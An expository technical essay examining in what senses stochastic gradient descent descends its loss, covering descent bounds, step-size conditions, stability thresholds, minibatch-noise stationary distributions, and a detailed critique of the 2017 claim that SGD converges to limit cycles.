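# Does stochastic gradient descent actually descend its loss?

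## What it would mean for training to descend a loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, someone picks a loss, a quantity that is large when the network's outputs are wrong and small when they are right, and runs an algorithm that repeatedly changes the weights to try to reduce it. Almost all such algorithms are variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The name implies that the algorithm descends the loss, which can mean several things, some truer than others.

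The difference matters because arguments about what training selects for often assume that training minimises the loss. That assumption is close enough to true if the weights only jitter around a downhill path. But if they circulate indefinitely or descend some other function, conclusions drawn from the loss alone may not describe what training selects for.

### The loss and the steps

Write w for the list of all the weights, and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i, for instance the squared difference between the network's prediction and the right answer. The full loss is the average over all n examples:

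L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, distinguish this average from the expected loss over every example that the source of the data could produce. The expected loss is what people care about, but with a finite training set they can only compute L. (If every step uses fresh examples from the source, the mathematics below applies to the expected loss instead.)

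The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of L, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step requires a pass through all n examples, which takes a lot of compute when n is in the millions. Minibatch SGD therefore uses a random batch of B examples and replaces ∇L with g, the average of their gradients. If all examples are equally likely to enter the batch, g equals ∇L on average. The difference between g and ∇L for a given batch is the minibatch noise.

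How much the noise matters depends on where the weights are. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a single-weight problem from Bertsekas. Each example's loss is a parabola, and the parabolas' lowest points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the full loss is lowest at 0. Far to the left of −1, a step on any example moves the weight to the right, so progress is fast at first. Between −1 and 1, some examples move the weight left and others right, so a step has a considerable chance of going the wrong way and progress slows drastically.

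Gradient flow is the idealised version with no noise and infinitely small steps, dw/dt = −∇L(w). By the chain rule, the loss along this path changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −‖∇L‖²

which is negative wherever the gradient is not zero. A path that always goes down can never return to a point it has left, so gradient flow has no closed orbits. Venturi, in *Conservative and gradient systems*, a set of course notes, describes gradient descent as the Euler method applied to this flow: move in a straight line for a time η, then compute the direction again. Gradient flow really does descend. Actual training differs from it in taking finite steps, in using a batch rather than all the data, and sometimes in using an update that is not a gradient of the loss in the first place.

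### Five claims

"Training descends the loss" could mean any of the following:

- Every step lowers the full loss.
- The expected step lowers it: from the current weights, the average over all the batches that might come up is a decrease.
- The smoothed path lowers it, although single steps, even expected ones, may go up.
- The weights settle where the loss is low, if training runs for long enough.
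- The average update follows some fixed function, which need not be the loss that anyone wrote down.

Training can easily descend a loss in one of these senses but not in another. A run can lower the loss at every step and still move slowly toward a poor solution. Weights that have settled into a low region keep moving under minibatch noise, and since the loss there is no longer falling on average, the expected step must raise it in some places about as much as it lowers it in others. For plain SGD, the claim that the average update follows the negative gradient of a fixed function is trivially true, because that update is −η∇L. The claim needs checking when an optimizer rescales the gradient or builds the update in some other way.

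### When a step goes down

Whether a finite step lowers the loss depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose that the second derivative of L is at most M in every direction. Then for any displacement d,

L(w + d) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w) · d + (M/2)‖d‖²

Putting in the gradient step d = −η∇L(w) gives the descent lemma, in which w′ stands for the weights after the step:

L(w) − L(w′) ≥ η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

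The slope lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖², and the curvature reduces that decrease by at most (η²M/2)‖∇L‖². The guaranteed decrease is positive whenever η < 2/M and is largest at η = 1/M. So every full-gradient step lowers the loss, provided that the curvature along the path has an upper bound M and the learning rate η is small enough for that bound.

For a minibatch, the displacement is −ηg. The average of g is ∇L, while the average of ‖g‖² is ‖∇L‖² + tr Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of g and its trace tr Σ is simply the summed variance of all the components. Hence, with E for the average over batches,

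E[L(w′)] ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(w)‖² + (η²M/2) tr Σ

The noise averages out of the slope term because it is as likely to help as to hurt, but it remains in the curvature term, which depends on the squared length of the step.

If M = 100 and η = 0.01, then ηM/2 is one half, and the inequality guarantees an expected decrease only while the squared gradient is larger than tr Σ. With η = 0.001, the squared gradient need only exceed a nineteenth of tr Σ. A bigger batch also helps, because averaging B independent draws divides the variance by B. But near a minimum the gradient goes to zero and the noise usually does not, so at any fixed learning rate there is a region around the minimum where the guarantee does not hold. At the exact minimum, a noisy step can only raise the expected loss. The exception is a network that fits every example perfectly, because every individual gradient is then zero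 and there is no noise.

Even where the expected step does go down, single steps may not. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, write out the bound before averaging, and it contains an extra term proportional to the inner product of the gradient and the noise. That term averages to zero but can have either sign on a given batch. An uphill step by itself is therefore weak evidence against descent. (Nor does a failure of the inequality prove that the loss rises, since M is a worst case over all directions and the actual step may go along a flatter one.)

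### Shrinking the steps

With a fixed learning rate, the noise term limits how small a loss can be guaranteed. Bottou and colleagues derive this limit for a strongly convex loss, one whose curvature is at least some c > 0 everywhere, so that it has a single minimum. If the noise variance tr Σ never exceeds σ² and η is at most 1/M, their bound on the expected excess loss shrinks toward ηMσ²/(2c). Halving η halves this limit but roughly doubles the number of steps needed to get close to it.

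The way around the floor is older than neural network training. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, were not minimising anything. They considered an experimenter who chooses a level x, observes a noisy response y, and wants the level at which the average response equals a target α. One of their applications is a test in which each trial gives only "response" or "nonresponse", as with a dose of a drug, and the aim is to find the dose at which a given fraction respond. Their rule is

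xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ)

with step sizes aₙ that shrink according to two conditions, in modern form

Σ aₙ = ∞ and Σ aₙ² < ∞

The sequence aₙ = 1/n meets both conditions. Steps of 1/n² shrink too fast. They add up to about 1.64, and a yes-or-no response never differs from its target by more than 1, so the experimenter could never get further than about 1.64 from the starting guess. Constant steps violate the condition on the squares, and the noise in the estimate never dies away. For sequences that meet both conditions, Robbins and Monro proved that the mean squared error goes to zero from any starting point, provided that the average response rises with x and the responses stay within fixed bounds.

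If y is a noisy measurement of the slope of a convex loss and α is zero, their rule is SGD. Bottou and colleagues show that for a strongly convex loss, if the steps shrink like 1/k with a suitable constant in front, the expected excess loss after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. So on a convex loss, shrinking steps support the claim that the weights settle where the loss is low, though individual steps may still raise the loss.

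Neural network losses are not convex, and there the guarantee is a good deal weaker. The argument is short. When η ≤ 1/M, the expected loss falls at each step by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖² − η²Mσ²/2. The total fall over K steps cannot exceed L(w₁) − L_inf, where w₁ is the starting point and L_inf is a lower bound on the loss. Adding up the steps and rearranging gives

average of E‖∇L‖² over K steps ≤ 2(L(w₁) − L_inf)/(ηK) + ηMσ²

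More training removes only the first term; removing the second requires a smaller learning rate. Under the Robbins–Monro conditions, expected squared gradients come arbitrarily close to zero as training continues. Ghadimi and Lan showed that, with suitable step sizes, a weight setting chosen at random from the training path has an expected squared gradient of at most ε after on the order of 1/ε² steps. Without noise, this takes on the order of 1/ε steps.

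However, the gradient can be small where the loss is not low. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* includes the example V = x²(x − 1)² + y², which has minima at (0, 0) and (1, 0), where V is zero. Halfway between them, at (½, 0), V is 1/16, but the gradient is still zero because the point is a saddle, with a minimum in the y direction and a local maximum in the x direction. A run that stopped there would satisfy every guarantee in the previous paragraph. For neural networks, the evidence that weights end up where the loss is low has to come mostly from experiments.

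### The threshold 2/η

The descent lemma gives a condition under which a step is safe. On a quadratic loss one can also see exactly what happens when the condition fails. Let L = Sx²/2, so that the curvature is S everywhere and the gradient is Sx. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

and x is multiplied by the same factor every time. It shrinks if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η.

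With η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. At S = 190 the factor is −0.9, so the weight x jumps across the minimum at each step but lands closer to it, and the loss shrinks by 19 per cent a step. At S = 210 the factor is −1.1, and the loss grows by 21 per cent a step. After fifty steps, x is about half a per cent of its starting size at S = 190 and 117 times its starting size at S = 210. The divergence comes entirely from the finite step, since there is no noise and gradient flow on the S = 210 loss goes smoothly to zero.

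With many weights, the calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold 2/η is about 22.2, and gradient descent converges in both directions. At η = 0.11 the threshold is about 18.2, and gradient descent diverges in the steep direction while still converging in the shallow one. Divergence in one direction is enough to make the run fail, so the quantity to watch is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpness of a quadratic is the same everywhere, but that of a neural network varies with the weights, and in real networks it crosses 2/η during training without the run diverging.

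### Potential functions and Lyapunov functions

The remaining claim, that the average update follows some fixed function, can be tested without knowing the function. The average update is a vector field F(w), an arrow at every setting of the weights. If F is the gradient of a function φ, called its potential, then the derivative of Fᵢ with respect to wⱼ is a second derivative of φ. The order of differentiation does not matter, so the Jacobian of F, the matrix of all these derivatives, must be symmetric. Venturi's notes also give the converse, that F has a potential if it is smooth, its domain has no holes, and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. His example is F = (2xy, x²), where both off-diagonal derivatives are 2x and the potential is x²y.

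The field (−y, x) is not the gradient of any function, because its off-diagonal derivatives, −1 and 1, are not equal. Its paths are circles around the origin, and no function can decrease all the way around a circle and return to its starting value. Any Jacobian splits uniquely into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, as *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) explains in its analysis of several learners with separate losses. A potential exists when the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere.

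Failing the test does not mean that nothing descends. Take a loss L and multiply its gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix P, that is, a symmetric matrix for which v · Pv > 0 for every nonzero v. The Jacobian of P∇L is PH, where H is the Hessian, and PH is symmetric only if P and H commute. For a concrete case, let L = (x² + 3y²)/2 and let P have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then PH has rows (2, 3) and (1, 6), which is not symmetric, and no function has P∇L as its ordinary gradient. Yet along the path dw/dt = −P∇L,

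dL/dt = −∇L · P∇L < 0

wherever the gradient is not zero. L is a Lyapunov function: it moves in only one direction along the path, even though the path is not the one of steepest descent.

This case is close to practice because many optimisers rescale the gradient before using it. The convergence results of Bottou and colleagues still hold for such updates if the eigenvalues of P stay within a fixed positive range and P is uncorrelated with the minibatch noise. A P computed from the same minibatch can violate the second condition. The learning rate also still has an upper limit. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of PH is about 6.65, so gradient descent with this P converges only for η below about 0.30.

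An update with a Lyapunov function is, in one sense, a gradient. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta et al., 2012) proves that if some function strictly falls along every path except at rest points, then one can choose a new way of measuring lengths and angles, possibly different at each point, that makes the motion steepest descent on that function. This holds everywhere except at the rest points. The claim that an update "follows some fixed function" is therefore demanding if it means an ordinary gradient, but much weaker if any geometry is allowed.

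An asymmetric Jacobian rules out a potential, but a Lyapunov function may still exist. For example, adding an inward pull to the circling field gives (−x − y, x − y), whose Jacobian is still asymmetric, but whose paths spiral into the origin, with x² + y² falling steadily as a Lyapunov function. Two standard updates in reinforcement learning, temporal-difference learning and the policy gradient with its discount factor left out, also have asymmetric Jacobians, and each must be checked separately for a Lyapunov function. A closed orbit, meaning a path that returns to its starting point, would rule out both a potential and a strict Lyapunov function.

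## Minibatch noise on a quadratic loss: where the weights settle

On a quadratic loss with a small enough learning rate, only minibatch noise can keep plain SGD away from the minimum. We can solve the equations exactly to find where the weights settle at a fixed learning rate, then ask how much of the answer carries over to neural networks.

### One weight

Let L = hx²/2, so that h is the curvature, and let the minibatch gradient be hx + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ² at every x. One step gives

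x′ = (1 − ηh)x − ηξ

The noise is independent of x, so squaring and averaging over batches gives

E[x′²] = (1 − ηh)²x² + η²σ²

The slope shrinks x² and the noise adds to it. The two effects cancel when x² equals

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

On average, a step lowers the loss when x² is larger than V and raises it when x² is smaller. Averaging the same equation over many runs shows that the variance stops changing when it reaches V, so V is also the stationary variance. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that x settles into the stationary distribution from any starting point if ηh is between 0 and 2, and that this distribution is Gaussian if the noise is.

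With η = 0.1, h = 1 and σ² = 1, V is 0.053 and the average excess loss, hV/2, is 0.026. (The general bound of Bottou and colleagues gives 0.05 for the same numbers.) A step raises the loss on average wherever x is within 0.23 of the minimum, which is one standard deviation of x. A Gaussian variable is within one standard deviation of its mean about 68 per cent of the time, so once this run has settled, the expected change in loss is positive at about two-thirds of the steps. These expected rises are at most 0.005, and larger expected falls further from the minimum offset them.

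The floor on the loss falls as η falls only because the noise in each SGD step has variance η²σ². In Langevin dynamics, a method from physics that deliberately adds noise, the variance added at each step is proportional to η rather than η². *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) shows that the excess loss then tends to half the temperature as η goes to zero.

### Several weights

With more than one weight, the noise has a shape as well as a size. The usual tool is a continuous-time model,

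dx = −Hx dt + √(2TD) dW, with T = η/(2B)

Here H is the Hessian, D is the covariance of single-example gradients, W is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and T acts as a temperature. In time η, which corresponds to one SGD step, the model moves the weights by −ηHx on average and adds noise with covariance 2TDη = η²D/B, the same as a batch of B examples adds.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reach this model through four assumptions: the noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant over the region that the weights explore, the steps are small, and the loss there is quadratic. The covariance Σ of the weights then changes at the rate −HΣ − ΣH + 2TD, so the stationary covariance satisfies

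HΣ + ΣH = 2TD

For finite steps the left side has an extra term, −ηHΣH. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that this discrete version has a stationary solution if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H, the same threshold as for gradient descent without noise.

Taking the trace of both sides shows that the average excess loss, tr(HΣ)/2, equals T tr(D)/2. It depends on the total amount of noise and not on the curvature. How the weights spread depends on both. If H is diagonal with entries hᵢ, the solution is

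Σᵢⱼ = 2T Dᵢⱼ / (hᵢ + hⱼ)

When H = diag(1, 3), the loss curves three times as sharply in the second direction as in the first. We can compare three kinds of noise on this loss.

| Noise covariance D | Stationary covariance Σ | Average excess loss | Circulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | T × diag(1, 1/3) | T | No |
| Equal to H | T × identity | 2T | No |
| Rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | T × rows (1, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/3) | T | Yes |

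When D is the identity, Σ is TH⁻¹ and the density is proportional to exp(−L/T). This is the Gibbs distribution, in which two settings of the weights with the same loss are equally likely.

When D equals H, the weights form a round cloud even though the valley is not round. A point one unit out in the steep direction is as likely as a point one unit out in the shallow direction, though its excess loss is three times as large. Such noise arises in linear regression when the model is correct and the label noise is independent of the inputs. Each example's gradient at the minimum is then its label noise times its input, which makes D proportional to H. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) restates a finite-step result for such noise, that the covariance of the weights never exceeds a fixed multiple of the identity.

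The distribution of a network's weights may be even further from Gibbs. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work by Feng and Tu with establishing that the weights fluctuate less in flatter directions, whereas under a Gibbs distribution they would fluctuate more. In the quadratic model, smaller fluctuations in flatter directions require noise that grows faster than the curvature from flatter to sharper directions.

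With the tilted noise in the last row, the distribution stops changing but the probability inside it keeps moving. The slope carries probability inward at velocity −Hx, and the noise spreads it from crowded regions to sparse ones at velocity TDΣ⁻¹x. The sum is

v = (−3x₁ + 12x₂, −4x₁ + 3x₂) / 13

which runs clockwise along the ellipses of constant density. These ellipses are tilted relative to the contours of the loss, so the flow goes uphill on parts of each loop. One loop takes 2π√(13/3), or about 13 units of time, which is some 1,300 steps at η = 0.01. But the slope pulls the weights in by a factor of e within one unit of time, so a path forgets where it was long before it has gone round. Anyone watching a single run would see jitter, with a slight clockwise bias that only shows up in long averages.

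The flow vanishes only if HΣ = TD, which means Σ = TH⁻¹D. A covariance matrix has to be symmetric, and H⁻¹D is symmetric exactly when H and D commute. So noise that is unequal across directions is enough to change where the weights settle, but they circulate only if H and D do not commute. Whether the weights of trained networks circulate noticeably is an empirical question. In all three cases the average update from any given point is still −η∇L.

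### Settling at a maximum

So far the noise has been the same at every x. In a network it varies with the weights, and it vanishes at some stationary points, such as the point where all the weights of a deep network are zero. SGD can then settle at a maximum of the loss.

Suppose the learning rate η is 1 and each batch has the loss cx²/2, where c is 0.9 or −1.0 with equal odds. The average curvature is −0.05, so the full loss is −0.025x², which has its maximum at 0. Each step multiplies x by 1 − c, which is either 0.1 or 2. Over a long run, about half the steps are of each kind, and one of each together multiply x by 0.2. Almost every path therefore converges to the maximum.

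Yet the expected loss falls at every step. The average of the squared factors is (0.01 + 4)/2 = 2.005, so E[x²] roughly doubles each time and the expected loss tends to minus infinity. After 20 steps, x has shrunk by a factor of about ten million on a path with ten steps of each kind, and only 0.6 per cent of paths are further from 0 than they started. But E[x²] has grown by a factor of about 1.1 million, and 95 per cent of this comes from the one path in a million that doubled every time. The expected step lowers the loss here at every point except 0, but we can't use that to predict where the weights go.

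The example is a slight variation on one by Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, in which one of the two outcomes sends x to exactly zero. What matters for a typical path is the average logarithm of the factor, and x goes to the maximum if

E[ln|1 − ηc|] < 0

With c equal to 0.9 or −1.0, this holds for η between about 0.11 and 1.55. Below that range, SGD escapes the maximum as it should, so a small enough learning rate fixes the problem completely in this case.

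Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that in one dimension the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. With many weights, the outcome depends instead on the sign of a Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of the log distance from the stationary point. In a matrix factorisation problem, they find a range of settings in which SGD collapses onto a low-rank saddle point, a simpler solution than the data require. The 2021 paper describes its examples as worst-case constructions, and neither result shows how often ordinary training ends up this way. Both results do show that averages over runs, such as the expected loss or the variance of the weights, can be misleading when the noise depends on the weights.

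### Flat valleys and heavy tails

Many networks have whole curves of minima. For example, a model with weights u and w might predict y as uwx, with loss (uwx − y)². The loss depends on the weights only through their product, so every point on the curve where uw has its best value is a minimum. Under gradient flow, u² − w² stays constant, so the starting point determines where on the curve the weights end up.

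With minibatch noise, the endpoint is different. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) show in the continuous-time model that |u² − w²| decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to η/B, until the two weights have equal size. Weaker minibatch noise only slows this decay, so at any positive noise level the weights end up balanced if training runs for long enough. Gradient descent with equal Gaussian noise added in every direction instead wanders along the curve without limit. The loss is the same all along the curve, so it cannot explain either outcome. Ziyin, Li and Ueda also found that in a two-layer ReLU network, the norms of the two layers became approximately but not exactly equal.

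They also solve the simplest regression, which predicts y as vx with a single weight v. The noise grows as v moves away from its best value, so the stationary distribution has power-law tails instead of Gaussian ones. The tails get heavier as η/B rises. Without regularisation, the average loss becomes infinite once η/B reaches E[x²]/Var[x²], which is 1/2 when x has a standard normal distribution.

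### Where the continuous-time model fails

That threshold of 1/2 comes from the continuous-time model, and for actual SGD with one example per batch it is wrong. A step multiplies the error in v by 1 − 2ηx² and adds label noise. For a standard normal x, the average of (1 − 2ηx²)² is 1 − 4η + 12η², which passes 1 at η = 1/3. At η = 0.4 the model has a finite variance, while the variance of real SGD grows by about 32 per cent a step. (Rare large excursions again do the damage. The average logarithm of the factor is negative at this learning rate, so a typical path stays near the minimum.)

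Ignashin and colleagues trace such failures to a missing term. When they expand the discrete update in powers of η, the η² part contains both the gradient noise and the square of the average gradient, but the standard model keeps only the noise. With constant noise, the omission is harmless at small learning rates. It changes 2 − ηh to 2 in the formula for V, which lowers V from 0.053 to 0.050 in the example with η = 0.1. If the curvature itself varies from batch to batch, the omission can change whether the variance is finite. Restoring the missing term gives the correct threshold, so their objection is to the standard model, not to every continuous-time model.

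Other papers accept the inaccuracy. *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018) cites proofs that the standard model's error is of order η, and that correcting the drift reduces it to order η². *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) acknowledges that the approximation can fail at large step sizes but defends it as a simplification that helps intuition. That defense seems right for the tilted-noise example, because the circulation appears even in the limit of small steps. The model is less trustworthy for deciding whether a particular learning rate is stable.

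Ignashin and colleagues also object that nearly flat directions effectively have no stationary distribution. The weights take on the order of 1/(ηh) steps to settle in a direction of curvature h. With h = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.01, that is a hundred million steps, and until then the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. In their experiments on vision and language models, there was a clear separation between directions in which the weights stayed confined and those in which the weights kept spreading. Over a run of ordinary length, the stationary covariance equation can describe only the confined directions.

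### Many minima

When a loss has several minima, no single quadratic can show which one the weights are most likely to be near in the long run. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for small η without using the continuous-time model. Malick, one of the paper's authors, calls that model "unsuitable for concentration questions" in a talk on the work, *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions* (2026). The difficulty is that moves between minima depend on very rare runs of noise.

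The method assigns every path through weight space a number A, which is larger the more the noise has to push against the gradient. SGD follows a path with probability of about exp(−A/η). From the paths between minima with the smallest A, the method computes an energy E for each minimum, and the share of time the weights spend near that minimum is proportional to exp(−E/η). If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and at every point, E is 2L/σ² and the result is a Gibbs distribution. The weights always spend less time near a saddle point or maximum than near some minimum, but the minimum with the lowest energy need not have the lowest loss.

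For example, let one minimum have loss 0 and the other loss 0.5, with a barrier between them at loss 1. Let the noise variance in each direction be 4 on the deeper side and 1 on the shallower side. The most likely path out of a basin is gradient flow in reverse, and its action is twice the climb in loss divided by the variance. The action is 0.5 for the deeper minimum and 1 for the shallower one. At η = 0.1, the weaker noise makes the long-run odds favour the shallower minimum by about e^(0.5/0.1) = e⁵, or 150 to one.

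This result may not carry over to networks, for two reasons. First, the theorem requires some noise in every direction. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) point out in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that with N examples the noise covers at most N − 1 directions, fewer than the number of weights in an overparameterised network. Second, escape from the deeper basin takes on the order of e^(0.5/η) steps, or about 5 × 10²¹ at η = 0.01. Barbieri and colleagues prove an upper bound on escape times that is likewise exponential in B/η and needs noise in only one direction. If a run never leaves its first basin, its distribution depends on where it started, whatever the long-run probability of each basin.

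### The free-energy experiments

Even if the weights do not follow a Gibbs distribution, their distribution might still reflect a similar trade-off between low loss and wide spread. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*. The free energy of a distribution is its average loss minus the temperature T times its entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread. The Gibbs distribution minimises free energy. They hypothesised that SGD at a fixed learning rate also minimises free energy, for some temperature that rises with the learning rate.

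In the main experiment, they trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They used a batch size of 128, ran for 1.6 million steps and tried 28 fixed learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 1. After every step they rescaled the weights to length one, so that changes in their norm could not alter the effective learning rate. A narrow version of the network with 8 channels could not fit all the training images, but a wide version with 64 channels could. They estimated entropy from the distances between 1,000 weight settings along a run, and defined temperature as the change in average loss per unit change in entropy from one learning rate to the next.

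For the narrow network, loss and entropy both levelled off at values that rose with the learning rate. The temperature rose smoothly over the range used to estimate it, from 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The results were the same for a second architecture, ResNet-18, and for CIFAR-100, a dataset with more classes.

This is decent evidence that the learning rate acts like a temperature, but weak evidence that the loss alone shapes the distribution. The procedure picks each temperature so that the observed run has lower free energy than the runs at other learning rates, and it never compares the run with any other distribution. All three quadratic cases above would pass this test. In d dimensions their average excess loss is T tr(D)/2 and their entropy is (d/2) ln T plus a constant, so the measured temperature would be T tr(D)/d. For the three kinds of noise that is T, 2T and T, all of which rise with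 the learning rate, even though only one of the distributions is Gibbs and one circulates. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics ...*, derive a true Gibbs distribution for networks whose output does not depend on the length of the weight vector, but only by assuming equal noise in all directions. The free-energy paper states that this assumption fails in practical networks.

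The wide network behaved like the narrow one at learning rates from 10⁻³ to about 5 × 10⁻³. At lower rates, loss and entropy kept falling without reaching a floor, and the temperature decayed toward zero. The authors attribute this to the lack of gradient noise at a minimum that fits every example. If they are right, the gradients of single examples should shrink in proportion to the full gradient as the weights approach the minimum. In the experiment they shrank more slowly, as the 0.78th power of the full gradient. On smaller subsets of the training images the exponent rose toward 1, which suggests that the wide network was not quite wide enough to fit all 50,000. Whether it would eventually have reached a floor on the full set is unknown, because the authors judged that finding out would take too many steps.

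## The 2017 claim that SGD runs in limit cycles

The tilted noise in the previous section made the weights circulate around a minimum, but too weakly to see in a single run. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, make the much stronger claim that in deep networks the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops, and that the weights can spend much of their time away from the loss's critical points, where its gradient is zero. If this were right, the weights would still be moving in a predictable direction after the loss had stopped falling.

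They are right that minibatch noise can move the peak of the stationary distribution away from the minimum of the loss, and that it can drive a probability current. But a probability current does not imply a limit cycle, and neither their experiments nor later ones show that SGD runs in limit cycles.

### From a current to a closed loop

Chaudhari and Soatto use the continuous-time model of the previous section, with temperature T = η/(2B) and a noise covariance D(w) that may vary with the weights. They assume that the model has exactly one stationary distribution, ρ, and define a potential from it:

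Φ(w) = −T ln ρ(w)

Rearranging gives ρ ∝ exp(−Φ/T), so ρ is the Gibbs distribution of Φ by construction. The paper's first theorem states that the free energy, with Φ in place of the loss, falls steadily as the distribution of the weights approaches ρ. This is the "variational inference" of the title, which means fitting a distribution by minimising a quantity such as this free energy. The theorem is correct but not specific to SGD. Up to a constant, this free energy is T times the relative entropy between the current distribution and ρ, and relative entropy to the stationary distribution never rises in any memoryless random process that has one.

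The next step compares Φ with the loss. If there were no current, ∇L would equal D∇Φ − T∇·D, where ∇·D is a correction that vanishes when the noise is the same everywhere. Chaudhari and Soatto call the remainder a force:

j = −∇L + D∇Φ − T∇·D

The velocity j equals the probability current divided by the density, so in the tilted-noise example it is v. One can think of j as the average of the velocities with which paths typically arrive at w and leave it. When every stretch of path is as likely to be followed forwards as backwards, which physicists call detailed balance, these two velocities cancel and j is zero.

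Chaudhari and Soatto then assume that j has zero divergence, ∇·j = 0, so the flow along j neither compresses nor spreads out. Stationarity already requires ∇·(jρ) = 0. Together, these conditions give j · ∇Φ = 0, so j runs along the level surfaces of Φ. They conclude from this that the most likely paths obey dw/dt = j and are closed.

They also derive how far the critical points of Φ lie from those of the loss, and this part largely survives. With one weight, the density peaks where L′ = −TD′. If L = x²/2 and the noise variance near the minimum is 1 + x, the peak is at x = −T, shifted toward the weaker noise. At η = 0.1 and a batch size of one, that is a shift of 0.05. (They state that Φ does not depend on η or B, which is wrong here, because Φ′ = (L′ + TD′)/D contains T.)

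### Where the argument breaks

The checks under this heading are not in the paper, and each takes only a few lines.

The assumption that j has zero divergence holds automatically on a quadratic loss with constant noise, but stationarity does not imply it in general. Chaudhari and Soatto justify it by the second law of thermodynamics, since it is enough to keep entropy production from going negative. But the term they need to remove from the entropy calculation is proportional to the integral of ρj · ∇(p/ρ), where p is the current distribution. Integration by parts turns this into an integral with ∇·(ρj) as a factor, and ∇·(ρj) is already zero. So the second law does not imply that j itself has zero divergence.

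Even if j did follow the level surfaces of Φ, the weights would not always return to their starting point. They do in two dimensions when the flow follows closed contours around a minimum, but they need not in four. Suppose we put two copies of the tilted-noise example side by side, and multiply both the loss and the noise covariance of the second copy by √2. The resulting j has zero divergence and follows the level surfaces of Φ exactly, but it turns the second pair of weights √2 times as fast as the first. When the first pair has completed k loops, the second has completed k√2, which is never a whole number, so the four weights together never return to where they started.

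Zero divergence also rules out the kind of limit cycle that the title suggests. A stable limit cycle draws in nearby paths, so a region around it must shrink onto it, but a flow with zero divergence preserves volume. The closed orbits in the two-weight example are nested ellipses, each with others arbitrarily close by, and none attracts nearby paths.

More seriously, SGD does not follow j. In their proof, Chaudhari and Soatto split the equation for the distribution of the weights into two parts, one of which describes only movement along j. Because that part has no randomness, they take its paths to be the most likely ones. But both parts act at once. In the tilted-noise example, the slope pulls the weights inward long before j could carry them around a loop. When the noise is small, the most likely path from a given starting point is gradient flow, because it is the only path that requires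 no noise. Gradient flow has no closed orbits.

Finally, they say that j is nonzero whenever the noise differs between directions. The previous section's case with D equal to H is a counterexample, since the noise there differs between directions but nothing circulates. The quadratic model also weakens their suggestion that circulation is crucial to good generalisation. They base this on the fact that small batches and high learning rates, which raise T, tend to produce networks that generalise well. In the quadratic model, raising T spreads the weights more widely but doesn't change j at any given point.

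### The double well

To show that SGD can converge to a limit cycle, Chaudhari and Soatto give an example with two weights. The potential is

Φ = (x₁² − 1)²/4 + x₂²/2

which has minima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle point between them at the origin. They don't derive j from a loss and its minibatch noise. They choose a rotating force by hand,

j = λ exp(Φ − (x₁² + x₂²)²/4) × (−x₂, x₁)

and then define the "gradient of the loss" as ∇Φ − j. When λ is large, they report, SGD converges to limit cycles around the saddle.

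No loss has this gradient, because it fails the symmetry test from the first section. In two dimensions, that test requires the curl, ∂F₂/∂x₁ − ∂F₁/∂x₂, to be zero everywhere. The curl of j at the origin is 2λe^(1/4), or about 2.6λ, and ∇Φ has zero curl, so it cannot cancel this. Chaudhari and Soatto are wrong to say that choosing the gradient directly is equivalent to constructing a noise covariance, because a real loss could not produce this rotation.

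The example also conflicts with the rest of their theory. Its noise is equal in all directions, and they prove that for such noise Φ is the loss itself, so j must be zero. The theory also requires j to have zero divergence, but in the example the divergence is proportional to x₁x₂(2 − x₁²) times a positive factor.

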